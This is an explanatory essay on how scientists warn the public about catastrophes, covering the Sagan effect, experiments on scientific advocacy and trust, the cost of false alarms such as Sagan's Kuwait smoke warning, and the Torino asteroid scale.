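The claims about understatement and overstatement are mostly about different statements. Hansen and Brysse's group were writing about committees and scientific papers, while the critics of RCP8.5 object to how people labelled a scenario when they used it. A committee can leave out rapid ice loss in the same years that reporters describe the worst emissions scenario as the expected future. Readers would then expect too little sea level rise and emissions that are too high.

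Forecasts about AI show a similar contrast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel's guesses on benchmarks were low, which is a reason to suspect that its other forecasts are too. But that doesn't show that the company leaders are right, because the truth could easily lie in between.

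Caution and dramatic warnings may even reinforce each other. NASA became more cautious after newspapers mocked its ozone warning. Hansen thought the IPCC was right to be careful, but that its caution meant other scientists had to say what it would not. If those scientists sound alarming, committees have one more reason to avoid sounding like them.

Exaggerating a little to make up for the committees' understatement would work only if a campaigner knew which figures were too low and by how much. If the engineers' official report understates the chance that the dam will burst, while the local paper exaggerates how deep the water would be, a speaker who makes everything sound worse will bring residents closer to the truth about the chance of a burst but further from the truth about the depth. Hansen disagreed in a better way. He gave the panel's figure, explained what it had left out, offered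 his own and admitted which part of it he could not prove.

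## Do colleagues punish scientists who become public figures?

Hansen thought that caution helped a scientist's career, and Brysse's group thought that researchers who overdramatise endanger their reputation among their peers. If so, a scientist who warns the public can harm her own career or reputation. The best-known version of this idea is the Sagan effect, named after Carl Sagan. Harvard refused him tenure in the 1960s, and the US National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992.

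Science Friday's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’* defines the "Sagan effect" as a belief among researchers that the more famous a scientist is, the worse her research must be. Others use the term for colleagues acting on that belief, for example by withholding jobs, grants and honours. Colleagues could still be doing this even if research shows that the belief is false.

### Harvard's refusal

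Carl Sagan became an assistant professor of astronomy at Harvard in 1963. According to the Academy's official memoir, written by his former student David Morrison (*Carl Sagan*, 2014), most students admired him and members of the public came to his lectures, called "Planets are Places", but many of the astronomers had reservations. Harvard told him that he would not get tenure, and he moved to Cornell in 1968.

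*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) says Sagan's biographers have shown that the refusal resulted directly from the belief that popularisers are poor scientists. The dates make this doubtful, because at Harvard Sagan was a popular lecturer but not yet a celebrity. His first major book for the general public came out in 1973, he began appearing regularly on *The Tonight Show* around 1977, and *Cosmos* followed in 1980.

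The better documented explanation is a pair of bad references. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine, Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate and one of Sagan's mentors at the University of Chicago, wrote to Harvard and MIT that Sagan's research was wordy, often useless and not to be trusted. In another letter, Urey wrote that he much preferred a young man like the chemist Stanley Miller, "who gets some experiments done instead of talking about them". He thought one of Sagan's papers unfit for any well-run journal, though another had impressed him more. Urey was criticising Sagan's research rather than his publicity. He apologised in September 1973, telling Sagan, "I have been completely wrong."

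Even this doesn't establish why Harvard turned Sagan down, since the letters don't show how much weight anybody gave them. Morrison mentions another possible reason, which is that many astronomers of the time considered the study of planets barely respectable and the study of possible life on them even less so. Harvard may have rejected Sagan as much for his subject as for his manner.

### The Academy's vote and its medal

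By 1992 Sagan was famous, so the Academy's vote is a better test. Gizmodo quotes an article in which Morrison describes the vote, which would normally have stayed secret. Opponents blocked Sagan in the first round, which forced a debate and a vote by the whole membership. He needed a two-thirds majority and got barely half. A member who wrote about the episode in *Discover* called Sagan one of the few people in the Academy's history whom it had provisionally elected and then individually rejected.

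The members' motives are much less certain. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford (in *Popular & Pilloried*) reports that the astronomy section supported Sagan and that the votes against him came from other sections, notably the particle physicists, who disliked his public persona. If so, the members best placed to judge his research wanted him elected. But Benford was describing other people's reasons, and some of them may have had other objections. Morrison writes that the quarrels over nuclear winter had made Sagan many enemies, and that by the end of the 1980s he was a controversial political figure.

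Two years later the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, for his popularising as well as his research. The medal shows that the institution valued his public work, but it doesn't contradict the Sagan effect, because a member who thought of him as a populariser and not a serious scientist could have opposed his election and still supported the medal.

Sagan played the matter down. According to the *Discover* account, he told Academy members at a later meeting that other scientists had criticized him, but that the disadvantages had mostly not been serious. He tactfully did not mention the vote.

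### Was Sagan a productive scientist?

Michael Shermer, a historian of science, tried to settle Sagan's scientific standing by counting his papers. In Skeptic's *The Measure of a Life*, he went through Sagan's 265-page, single-spaced curriculum vitae and found 500 scientific papers, 67 of them in *Science* and *Nature*. From 1983 until his death, when he was also campaigning about nuclear war, Sagan published more than one paper a month. Morrison gives a lower total of "more than 300", perhaps because he counted more strictly, but that is still a productive career.

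Shermer couldn't find the data to compare Sagan with the average Academy member, so he used four eminent members instead, Jared Diamond, Stephen Jay Gould, Ernst Mayr and E. O. Wilson. He found that Sagan's output was comparable to theirs. This is a demanding standard but an odd one, because all four worked mainly on evolution and natural history, where publishing habits differ from those in astronomy. Gould was also a famous populariser, with 288 columns in *Natural History*, so his membership suggests that fame alone did not keep people out of the Academy.

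A count of papers also can't settle an argument about their quality. Joshua Lederberg, a biologist who had often defended Sagan, said that Sagan "didn't build a body of work on one particular topic". Morrison, who admired Sagan, says that he usually left the details to others and that most of his papers were collaborations. Morrison also recalls Sagan telling the team for the Galileo mission to Jupiter that he could no longer work on it because all his time was committed to "saving the world from nuclear war". So a colleague might honestly have thought that publicity was taking Sagan away from science, even while papers with his name on them kept appearing.

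*Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* (2014) calls the name "Sagan effect" something of a misnomer because Sagan published so much. The name does fit him badly if it means that famous scientists do little research, but his output makes him a better example if it means that colleagues penalise them unfairly.

### Popularisers in French laboratories

One career can't show how scientists usually treat their famous colleagues. Jensen's team studied researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, whose staff must list their public activities in an annual report. The team matched the 2004 to 2006 reports of 3,659 researchers with reliable publication records. About 41 per cent had done at least one thing for a general audience in those three years, such as giving a public talk, visiting a school or talking to a reporter.

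The main measure of research was the h-index divided by the length of the person's career. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have each received at least 20 citations. Popularisers did slightly better than other researchers in every broad field, though the gap was too small in chemistry and engineering to rule out chance. They also published 2.38 papers a year, against an average of 2.28 for the whole sample. The difference in the adjusted index was larger for people who had appeared in the press, who scored 0.82 against 0.70 for those who had not. Researchers who took part in laboratory open days did no better than others.

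The team then looked at 586 researchers who had applied for promotion to a senior post, of whom 179 succeeded. Among candidates of the same age, sex, field and citation record, popularising raised the odds of success by about half, which would turn a 30 per cent chance into about 39 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. In earth sciences and astrophysics, the category nearest to Sagan's work, popularisers did worse than other candidates, but this could easily be chance too. Jensen and colleagues concluded that outreach has almost no effect on careers, good or bad.

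### How a penalty could stay hidden

The French results refute the idea that popularisers are failed researchers, but they are much weaker evidence that colleagues don't punish them. Suppose a laboratory has twenty scientists, ten who publish three papers a year and ten who publish four. The promotion committee requires three, but quietly deducts one from the count of anybody who has been on television. Only the scientists who publish four can go on television and still meet the requirement, and five of them do. Those five publish more than their colleagues on average, even though the committee penalises them.

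Everybody then wins promotion. Anyone studying the laboratory would find that the five television scientists publish more than their colleagues and do just as well in their careers. This closely resembles the French result, even though the committee penalises all five and the penalty keeps ten other people off the air.

Jensen's team found that senior researchers popularise more than junior ones of the same age. Journalists prefer to interview distinguished scientists, which would produce this pattern even if colleagues punished no one. The team thought this preference was part of the explanation, but could not tell how much of the pattern came from it and how much from junior researchers' fears.

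CNRS researchers also hold permanent posts, so nobody in the sample could be denied tenure as Sagan was at Harvard. A young scientist who lost a job because of her publicity would be missing from the data.

### What scientists say about their colleagues

Asking scientists directly avoids some of these problems. In a 2006 Royal Society survey, which Jensen's team cites, 20 per cent said that scientists who engage with the public are less well regarded by their peers. A year later the psychologists Ellen Poliakoff and Thomas Webb asked academics and postgraduates about taking part in public events. People who stayed away tended to have no experience of such events, think them pointless or unenjoyable, feel they lacked the skills, or believe their colleagues didn't take part. Lack of career recognition was not an important reason.

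American researchers complained more about the lack of reward for outreach. In the interviews reported in *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* (2012), about 31 per cent blamed universities for poor outreach, saying that universities value research above everything else and give scientists little help with other work. Scientists felt that outreach earned them little credit towards tenure. Talking to reporters takes time away from research, so it can hurt a career even if no colleague disapproves.

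Stronger stories come from scientists who are already well known. The neuroscientists Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik and the journalist Devin Powell contacted 190 prominent communicators for Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (2016), and 81 replied. Many said that outreach had helped their careers, others reported mixed effects, and some reported mostly harm. One man, whom they call Roger Smith, became famous after publishing a discovery in *Science*. Reviewers then began rejecting his grant applications, with remarks about his "overexposed" work, and he stopped talking to the press. The roboticist Dennis Hong said that he appears on television in South Korea but keeps quiet about it in the United States.

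The survey was informal, and more than half of those contacted didn't answer. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the survey reached only people who had become successful communicators, so it missed anyone whom colleagues had discouraged early on. Researchers whose grant applications fail also have a reason to blame jealousy, though in Smith's case the reviewers' comments support his account.

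More recent writing has not settled how common such treatment is. In *How stupid has science been?* (2025), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argues that American science disparaged communicating with the public, and that this partly explains why the public has been slow to defend scientists against attacks by the US government. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure what happened to scientists who did communicate with the public.

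### Who can afford to speak

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate and bestselling author, told Scientific American that an assistant professor who writes for a general audience will probably not get tenure, "because you're not serious". Daniel Gilbert of Harvard, another bestselling psychologist, also advised young colleagues to wait. He started writing for the public only after he became a full professor.

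If young scientists follow this advice, it works as a penalty that nobody has to impose. Women and members of ethnic minorities hold fewer of the senior posts in American universities, so a rule of silence until tenure silences a larger share of them. Some also face pressure to speak publicly. Raychelle Burks, a Black chemist, joked that journalists seemed to find her by searching for "minority scientist", and the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz described such requests as an additional job.

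None of this shows that colleagues judge a woman's publicity more harshly than a man's. Jensen's *A statistical picture of popularization activities and their evolutions in France* follows 7,086 CNRS researchers from 2004 to 2009 and finds that 60.9 per cent of women had done some outreach, against 57.4 per cent of men. But these figures measure who takes part, not the consequences for them, and women might do slightly more outreach while also suffering more for it.

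### Fame, simplification and campaigning

Suppose the engineer who warned about the dam finds her colleagues turning cold toward her. They may resent her weekly television appearances. They may think she misled the town by leaving out the poor data on the rock. Or they may object to her demand that the town demolish the dam, because they would rather reinforce it or think engineers should stay out of such decisions.

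The French study addresses none of these complaints well. It counted a researcher as a populariser after a single school visit in three years, whereas Sagan's curriculum vitae lists 1,380 popular articles, interviews and similar items. It also recorded the kind of event each scientist took part in, but not whether she gave her caveats or recommended a policy. The *Scientific American* survey is closer to the question of fame, but a reviewer who calls somebody's work "overexposed" may mean that its author appears too often or that she claims too much. Members of the Academy could have held all three complaints against Sagan when they voted, and ballots don't record reasons.

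Real fame is also rare, which makes it hard to study. *They never appear on TV* (2025), a study of how the public in South Africa and Germany sees scientists, leaves open whether lasting visibility has become widespread or remains limited to a few people such as Einstein and Sagan. The COVID-19 pandemic made many more scientists public figures, including the virologist Christian Drosten in Germany. A better test than counting school visits would be to compare their later grants and honours with those of equally accomplished colleagues who stayed out of the news.

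How the penalty affects Schneider's bind depends on what colleagues object to. If they penalise only simplification, and judge it fairly, a scientist has a selfish reason to keep her caveats, so warnings become more honest. If they penalise fame, careful and careless speakers suffer equally, so warnings become rarer but no better. Penalising campaigning would push scientists to act in Pielke's role of honest broker or to hide their policy preferences, which he thinks is worse than open advocacy.

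Researchers could separate these reactions with an experiment like the one in which students rated cancer scientists who admitted the limits of their work. They would show scientists several interviews with an invented colleague, varying how famous she is, whether she gives her caveats and whether she asks for a policy, and then ask whether they would fund her. Until somebody does this, scientists can't assume that careful wording will protect them. The particle physicists might have voted against Sagan even if he had told *Parade*'s readers about the thousand warheads.

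## Do campaigning and false alarms cost public trust?

Sagan's colleagues decided which honours he received, but a scientist who warns of catastrophe also needs the trust of people who don't read scientific papers. Scientists might lose that trust by taking sides in politics, as Büntgen fears, or by warning of a disaster that never comes.

### Six posts by an invented scientist

In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia tested the first fear. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they gave 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. The posts went step by step from science to advocacy:

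1. A recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million.
2. The risks and impacts of climate change.
3. The pros and cons of several climate policies.
4. A call for action on climate change, with no particular policy.
5. A call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants.
6. A call to build more nuclear power plants.

People found Wilson about equally credible after any of the first five posts. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the drop as slight. None of the posts noticeably changed people's trust in the wider scientific community.

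In Pielke's terms, Wilson is an honest broker in the third post and an issue advocate in the fifth, and taking a side there did not lower his ratings. Only the sixth post lowered them, and Kotcher's team suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power and not to advocacy as such. That post was realistic, since it is close to what James Hansen has said in public.

The experiment was a mild test, though. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors noted that participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. They also saw only a short post, which is easy to ignore, and did not hear the interview in which Wilson argued his case. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

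### A journal endorses a candidate

In 2020 *Nature* went much further than Wilson by endorsing Joe Biden for president and criticising Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021 in which half of 4,260 Americans were shown a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new page design. The table gives the endorsement's effect, in standard deviations, among people who supported either candidate.

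| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Humans are causing climate change | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The first figure is very large for an experiment of this kind. About 73 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen Trump supporter who had not read about the endorsement would rate *Nature*'s knowledge higher than one who had. Among Biden supporters, only the gain of 0.11 was clearly distinguishable from chance.

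Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. As the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants free articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

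The loss of trust was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. This suggests that the message taught people something about the journal and did not just put them in a bad mood. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general also fell.

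### Scientists' politics on Twitter

Few scientists who warn of a catastrophe endorse a presidential candidate, but many show their politics in smaller ways. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, analysed the Twitter posts of almost 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 per cent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users.

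They then asked about 1,700 Americans to rate invented scientists, each with a short Twitter biography and one real post. Respondents found the politically neutral scientist the most credible. They found moderate Democrats 7 per cent less credible than the neutral scientist, moderate Republicans 9 per cent less, strong Democrats 11 per cent less and strong Republicans 39 per cent less. Most of the loss came from respondents on the other side politically. Democratic respondents found the strong Republican 60 per cent less credible than the neutral scientist, and Republicans found the strong Democrat 26 per cent less credible. Republicans preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist by about 3 per cent.

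Another part of the experiment is as awkward for honest brokers as these results are for campaigners. Alabrese and her co-authors showed people an economist who gave no sign of political allegiance and posted about new research finding that certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans found this economist 12 per cent less credible than one who posted about economic theory, while Democrats found the same economist about 9 per cent more credible. So a scientist can lose the trust of part of the audience merely by reporting a finding that suits the other side.

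The team also surveyed 128 scientists, who overestimated how much credibility they would lose by posting about politics. Some scientists may therefore be keeping quiet about more issues than they need to.

### Approval in surveys, losses in experiments

When asked directly, most people don't object to scientists who take part in politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions of this kind, so roughly half must have agreed.

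Such answers are compatible with the experimental losses, partly because an average can hide opposite reactions. In Zhang's experiment, Biden supporters, who were about 60 per cent of those analysed, came to trust *Nature*'s knowledge slightly more, but Trump supporters lost so much trust that the average still fell by about 0.27 standard deviations. A majority might therefore have approved of the endorsement even though it lowered average trust. Cologna and colleagues found that people who disapprove of scientists' involvement tend to be right-leaning or conservative, and those who approve already trust scientists.

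The question also differs, because someone who agrees that scientists should advocate policies is probably imagining policies she likes, whereas the people who read Wilson's last post were reacting to nuclear power. She can also believe that scientists have a right to campaign and still discount what a campaigner tells her, as she would with a lawyer. The German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* found a similar gap. In April 2020, 81 per cent agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science, but Germans were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics.

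How much trust a scientist loses by campaigning therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the audience connects the cause with a party. An engineer who campaigns to have a dam reinforced is in Wilson's position and probably loses little. Sagan may have started in that position, but his findings counted against Reagan's missile defences, and he was probably closer to *Nature*'s position by the time the Marshall Institute was organising against him. Scientists can't fully control whether their cause becomes partisan, because politicians can adopt or attack a warning whatever the scientist says.

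### Ninety-five false alarms in a hundred

A scientist who never mentions policy can still lose trust if the disaster they warned of doesn't happen. Most sound warnings of an unlikely flood turn out to be false alarms. If a hundred independent glacier teams each warned a town of a 5 per cent chance of a flood within twenty years, and all were right about the odds, there would be an average of 95 false alarms, and usually between 91 and 99.

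Suppose a town thinks it equally likely that the team is accurate and that it exaggerates, calling a 1 per cent risk 5 per cent. The town's lake would stay put 95 per cent of the time if the team is accurate and 99 per cent of the time if it exaggerates. After twenty quiet years, the town should raise its suspicion of exaggeration only from 50 per cent to about 51. If the same scientists had given twenty independent warnings of this kind and nothing had happened, that suspicion should rise to about 70 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to grow more wary after many false alarms, but not to lose faith after a single one.

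This only works if the team gave the odds. If its leader had said that the lake would flood the town, twenty years without a flood would prove her wrong. The warnings must also be independent, because teams that shared a faulty model of melting ice would all be wrong together.

### Salting the roads

Psychologists at the University of Washington tested how people react to a long run of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a town's roads in winter. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for 354 students. On each of 60 nights, a student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 of pretend money to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent.

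Most students also got advice from a computer. For some, it recommended salt when the chance of frost was as low as 10 per cent, which produced many false alarms. For others, the threshold was 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability of frost, and the table averages the two halves. In the last column, 1.00 means that students matched the advice no more often than students who never received it.

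| Computer advises salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The trust column shows a cry-wolf effect. Trust was a little under half a standard deviation higher among students who got the fewest false alarms than among those who got the most. But the students with the fewest false alarms also ignored the advice most, perhaps because it had failed to warn them of 11 freezing nights. Among students who got only advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, the sort of change a cautious forecaster might consider, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

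Printing the probability beside the advice did much more. At the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991 (d of about 0.9), and students followed the advice more often (d of about 0.6). Their trust also rose (d of about 0.4), though this could be chance. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, so students who got only the advice would have done better on average by doing that.

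This supports Schneider's view that scientists should state the odds, but LeClerc also reports that stating them can discourage precautions when the odds are low. In earlier experiments, when the chance of frost was about 17 to 23 per cent and salting was still the better choice, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature. A town told that the chance of disaster is 5 per cent may likewise decide not to build a wall it needs. LeClerc suggests telling people how much greater the odds are than usual, but notes that in medicine such comparisons can frighten people into needless precautions.

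The game also had far fewer false alarms than most catastrophe warnings would produce. Even the computer that warned most readily was right about a third of the time it gave a warning, while the glacier teams would be right one time in twenty.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences in the storms and the places they hit. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They estimated that this effect was about as large as that of the warning time people got.

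Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence that false alarms do serious harm, but it is not an experiment, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they couldn't measure. A survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) partly supports their finding. People took less protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false. But their estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true rate, so they can't simply have been keeping count of false alarms.

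Other evidence is more reassuring. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricanes suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. In a study of car warning systems, drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could tell what had caused them. A glacier team might therefore keep more trust by returning to the town to explain why the lake had held.

Officials who fear the cry-wolf effect can also do harm. *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes how emergency agencies may play down a flood or bushfire, or delay the warning, because they worry that the public will tire of hearing about it. The students whose computer missed 11 freezing nights also had a system that warned too little.

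### The smoke from Kuwait

Sagan gave the best-known false alarm in this history seven years after his nuclear winter articles. In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, many people expected the Iraqis to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned on the television programme *Nightline* that the smoke could have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which led to a "year without a summer" in 1816. He feared that the smoke would rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. S. Fred Singer, who had questioned nuclear winter in *Nature*, said on the same programme that the smoke would stay low and that rain would remove it within days.

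The Iraqis set more than 600 wells on fire, and crews took until November to put them all out. The smoke near the fires was as dark as Sagan expected. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through it that spring and reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf region. But most of the smoke stayed within a few kilometres of the ground, far below the stratosphere, and harvests in South Asia were not harmed.

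The smoke stayed low because the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, and no column of hot air was strong enough to carry soot into the stratosphere. Hobbs and Radke also found that the fires gave off fewer particles than expected and that the smoke was less black, so sunlight warmed it less and gave it less lift. At that height, clouds and rain could remove it within days. Singer had underestimated how high the smoke would rise, but his prediction was much closer than Sagan's.

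Sagan listed the episode among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He wrote that noon had been pitch black over the Gulf and that temperatures there had dropped by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. He also admitted to omission, in the terms of the dam example: "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations".

He had warned only that the smoke might rise so high, so the outcome alone doesn't show that his warning was unreasonable. But he gave no probability. Had he said "one chance in ten", viewers could have seen the clear skies over India as the more likely of the two outcomes he had described. Without a figure, they could easily remember him as having predicted a disaster.

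### Does distrust spread to other subjects?

Nobody seems to have measured whether Kuwait made people doubt nuclear winter, or whether either episode made them doubt climate warnings. The students in the salting game received the same kind of warning from the same computer, and most tornado research looks at how people respond to later tornado warnings. The ClimateSight reader who distrusted all environmental forecasts after Ehrlich's famine prediction shows that distrust can spread to other warnings, but he is a single case.

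Zhang's experiment is the nearest comparison, although it tested an endorsement by *Nature* and not a failed forecast. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust in American scientists by between a sixth and a quarter as much as it reduced trust in *Nature*. It made no detectable difference to whether people believed a statement about climate change shown under *Nature*'s name. If false alarms work the same way, they mostly damage trust in the person who gave the warning and have little effect on trust in other scientists or on other subjects.

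It would also be reasonable for listeners to react this way, because a failed warning is evidence against a later one only if the two share something, such as a source or an assumption. Sagan warned about both Kuwait and nuclear winter, and both warnings depended on how high sunlight would lift soot. People who trusted his account of nuclear winter less after 1991 had some reason to, although smoke from burning cities might rise differently from smoke from scattered oil wells. Kuwait is no reason to doubt an astronomer's warning about an asteroid, which depends on neither Sagan nor soot.

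## The Torino scale: a fixed scale for asteroid warnings

In March 1998, astronomers raised a false alarm about a possible asteroid impact. The following year they adopted the Torino scale, which sets in advance what to tell the public about such a threat.

### A scare that lasted a day

In December 1997 Jim Scotti, an observer in Arizona, discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide. An asteroid that size could cause a global ecological catastrophe. Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March 1998 he announced that 1997 XF11 would pass about 46,000 km from the centre of the Earth in October 2028. In a note for reporters he wrote that the chance of a collision was "small, but one is not entirely out of the question". The story made headlines around the world.

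*Case Study* (Chapman, 1998) goes through the episode day by day. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist, took part in the quarrel that followed, so he is not a neutral witness. By his account, Marsden had been holding back the latest observations until his monthly publication and consulted nobody before the announcement. Once Marsden released the data, Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found within hours that the probability of an impact in 2028 was essentially zero.

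Marsden withdrew the warning late on 12 March, after astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. He put the new miss distance at 600,000 miles (nearly a million kilometres). The public therefore heard that new data had removed the danger. But in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, Chapman (1998) calls the old photographs "icing on the cake", because the data Marsden already had were enough to rule out an impact.

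Marsden thought that his announcement had been vital for finding the old photographs, and he complained of other astronomers' apathy towards the asteroid (Marsden, 1999). *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) lists the possible impacts implied by the observations up to 4 March 1998. It lists none in 2028, but gives a one in 50,000 chance of an impact in 2040. So the asteroid did deserve a closer look, though not for the reason Marsden gave the press.

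The word "small" caused much of the trouble. *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, a status note from that June, says the word was "largely subjective" because nobody had yet calculated a probability. Chapman reports that other people took it to mean a chance of more than one in 1,000. The chance that some undiscovered asteroid of that size would hit the Earth before 2028 was about one in 10,000, so readers couldn't tell whether "small" meant a higher or lower risk than that.

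Nobody had spent public money on precautions, and Chapman thought the mistake less serious than a failed earthquake forecast. But astronomers lost some credibility. The radio commentator Daniel Schorr asked, "couldn't they have waited a few days before scaring us half to death?"

### Two inputs and eleven levels

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his idea for asteroid warnings to Carl Sagan over dinner in 1992, according to *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005). Sagan promptly offered the support of the Planetary Society, which he had co-founded. An IAU working group adopted the scale in 1999 at a meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian).

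Astronomers rate a possible impact in three steps:

1. From the asteroid's observed positions, they calculate the probability that it will hit the Earth on a particular date.
2. They estimate the energy of the impact from the asteroid's speed and mass. The speed follows from the orbit, but they usually have to infer the mass from the asteroid's brightness. A large dark asteroid can look like a small pale one. Luckily, dark asteroids also tend to be less dense, so Chesley and colleagues reckon that the estimate is usually within a factor of about two.
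3. They look up the two numbers on a chart, where each region has a level from 0 to 10 and a colour.

NASA's *Torino Scale* gives the current wording, which the table shortens.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No chance of a collision, or effectively none, or an object too small to matter |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery, with a collision "extremely unlikely" |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass, with a collision "very unlikely" |
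| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1 per cent chance of localized destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1 per cent chance of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 and 7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe, with a very close encounter at level 7 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global destruction |

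The level doesn't depend on how soon the impact would come. Binzel wanted astronomers to always give the date with the level, and some of the level descriptions mention time. At levels 3 and 4, for example, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away.

The first version of the scale frightened people. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". For level 1, astronomers meant only that somebody should keep tracking the object, but Binzel told Rayl that the public heard "uh-oh, astronomers are worried". Yeomans, who managed NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, said the warnings had also hurt NASA's credibility. He told Adler (2005, *Impact risk scale revised*) that people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

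Astronomers therefore rewrote the descriptions, in a revision announced in April 2005, but kept the calculations the same. The new descriptions of levels 2 to 4 say that the object merits "attention by astronomers", and those of levels 1 to 4 say that new observations will probably move it to level 0.

The Torino scale eases Schneider's bind, because an astronomer who says "it's a 1" doesn't have to strike a balance between being effective and being honest. Astronomers settled the scale's wording, including the main caveat, before anybody knew which asteroid it would describe. An astronomer using the scale also has less opportunity to pick alarming words for an asteroid she is studying.

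Some astronomers wanted to keep possible impacts secret until they had more data. The working group decided instead to publish them after a few days of checking. Binzel knew that reporters would describe some later all-clears as mistakes, and said that weather forecasters face the same problem with hurricanes.

### The specialists' scale

Nearly all the possible impacts that astronomers find are at level 0, so specialists needed a finer measure to decide which objects to observe first. Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a predicted impact with the ordinary risk from objects of at least the same energy:

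PS = log10(P / (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The frequency f is the average number of impacts on Earth per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a random one in the same period, −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 means it is a hundred times as likely.

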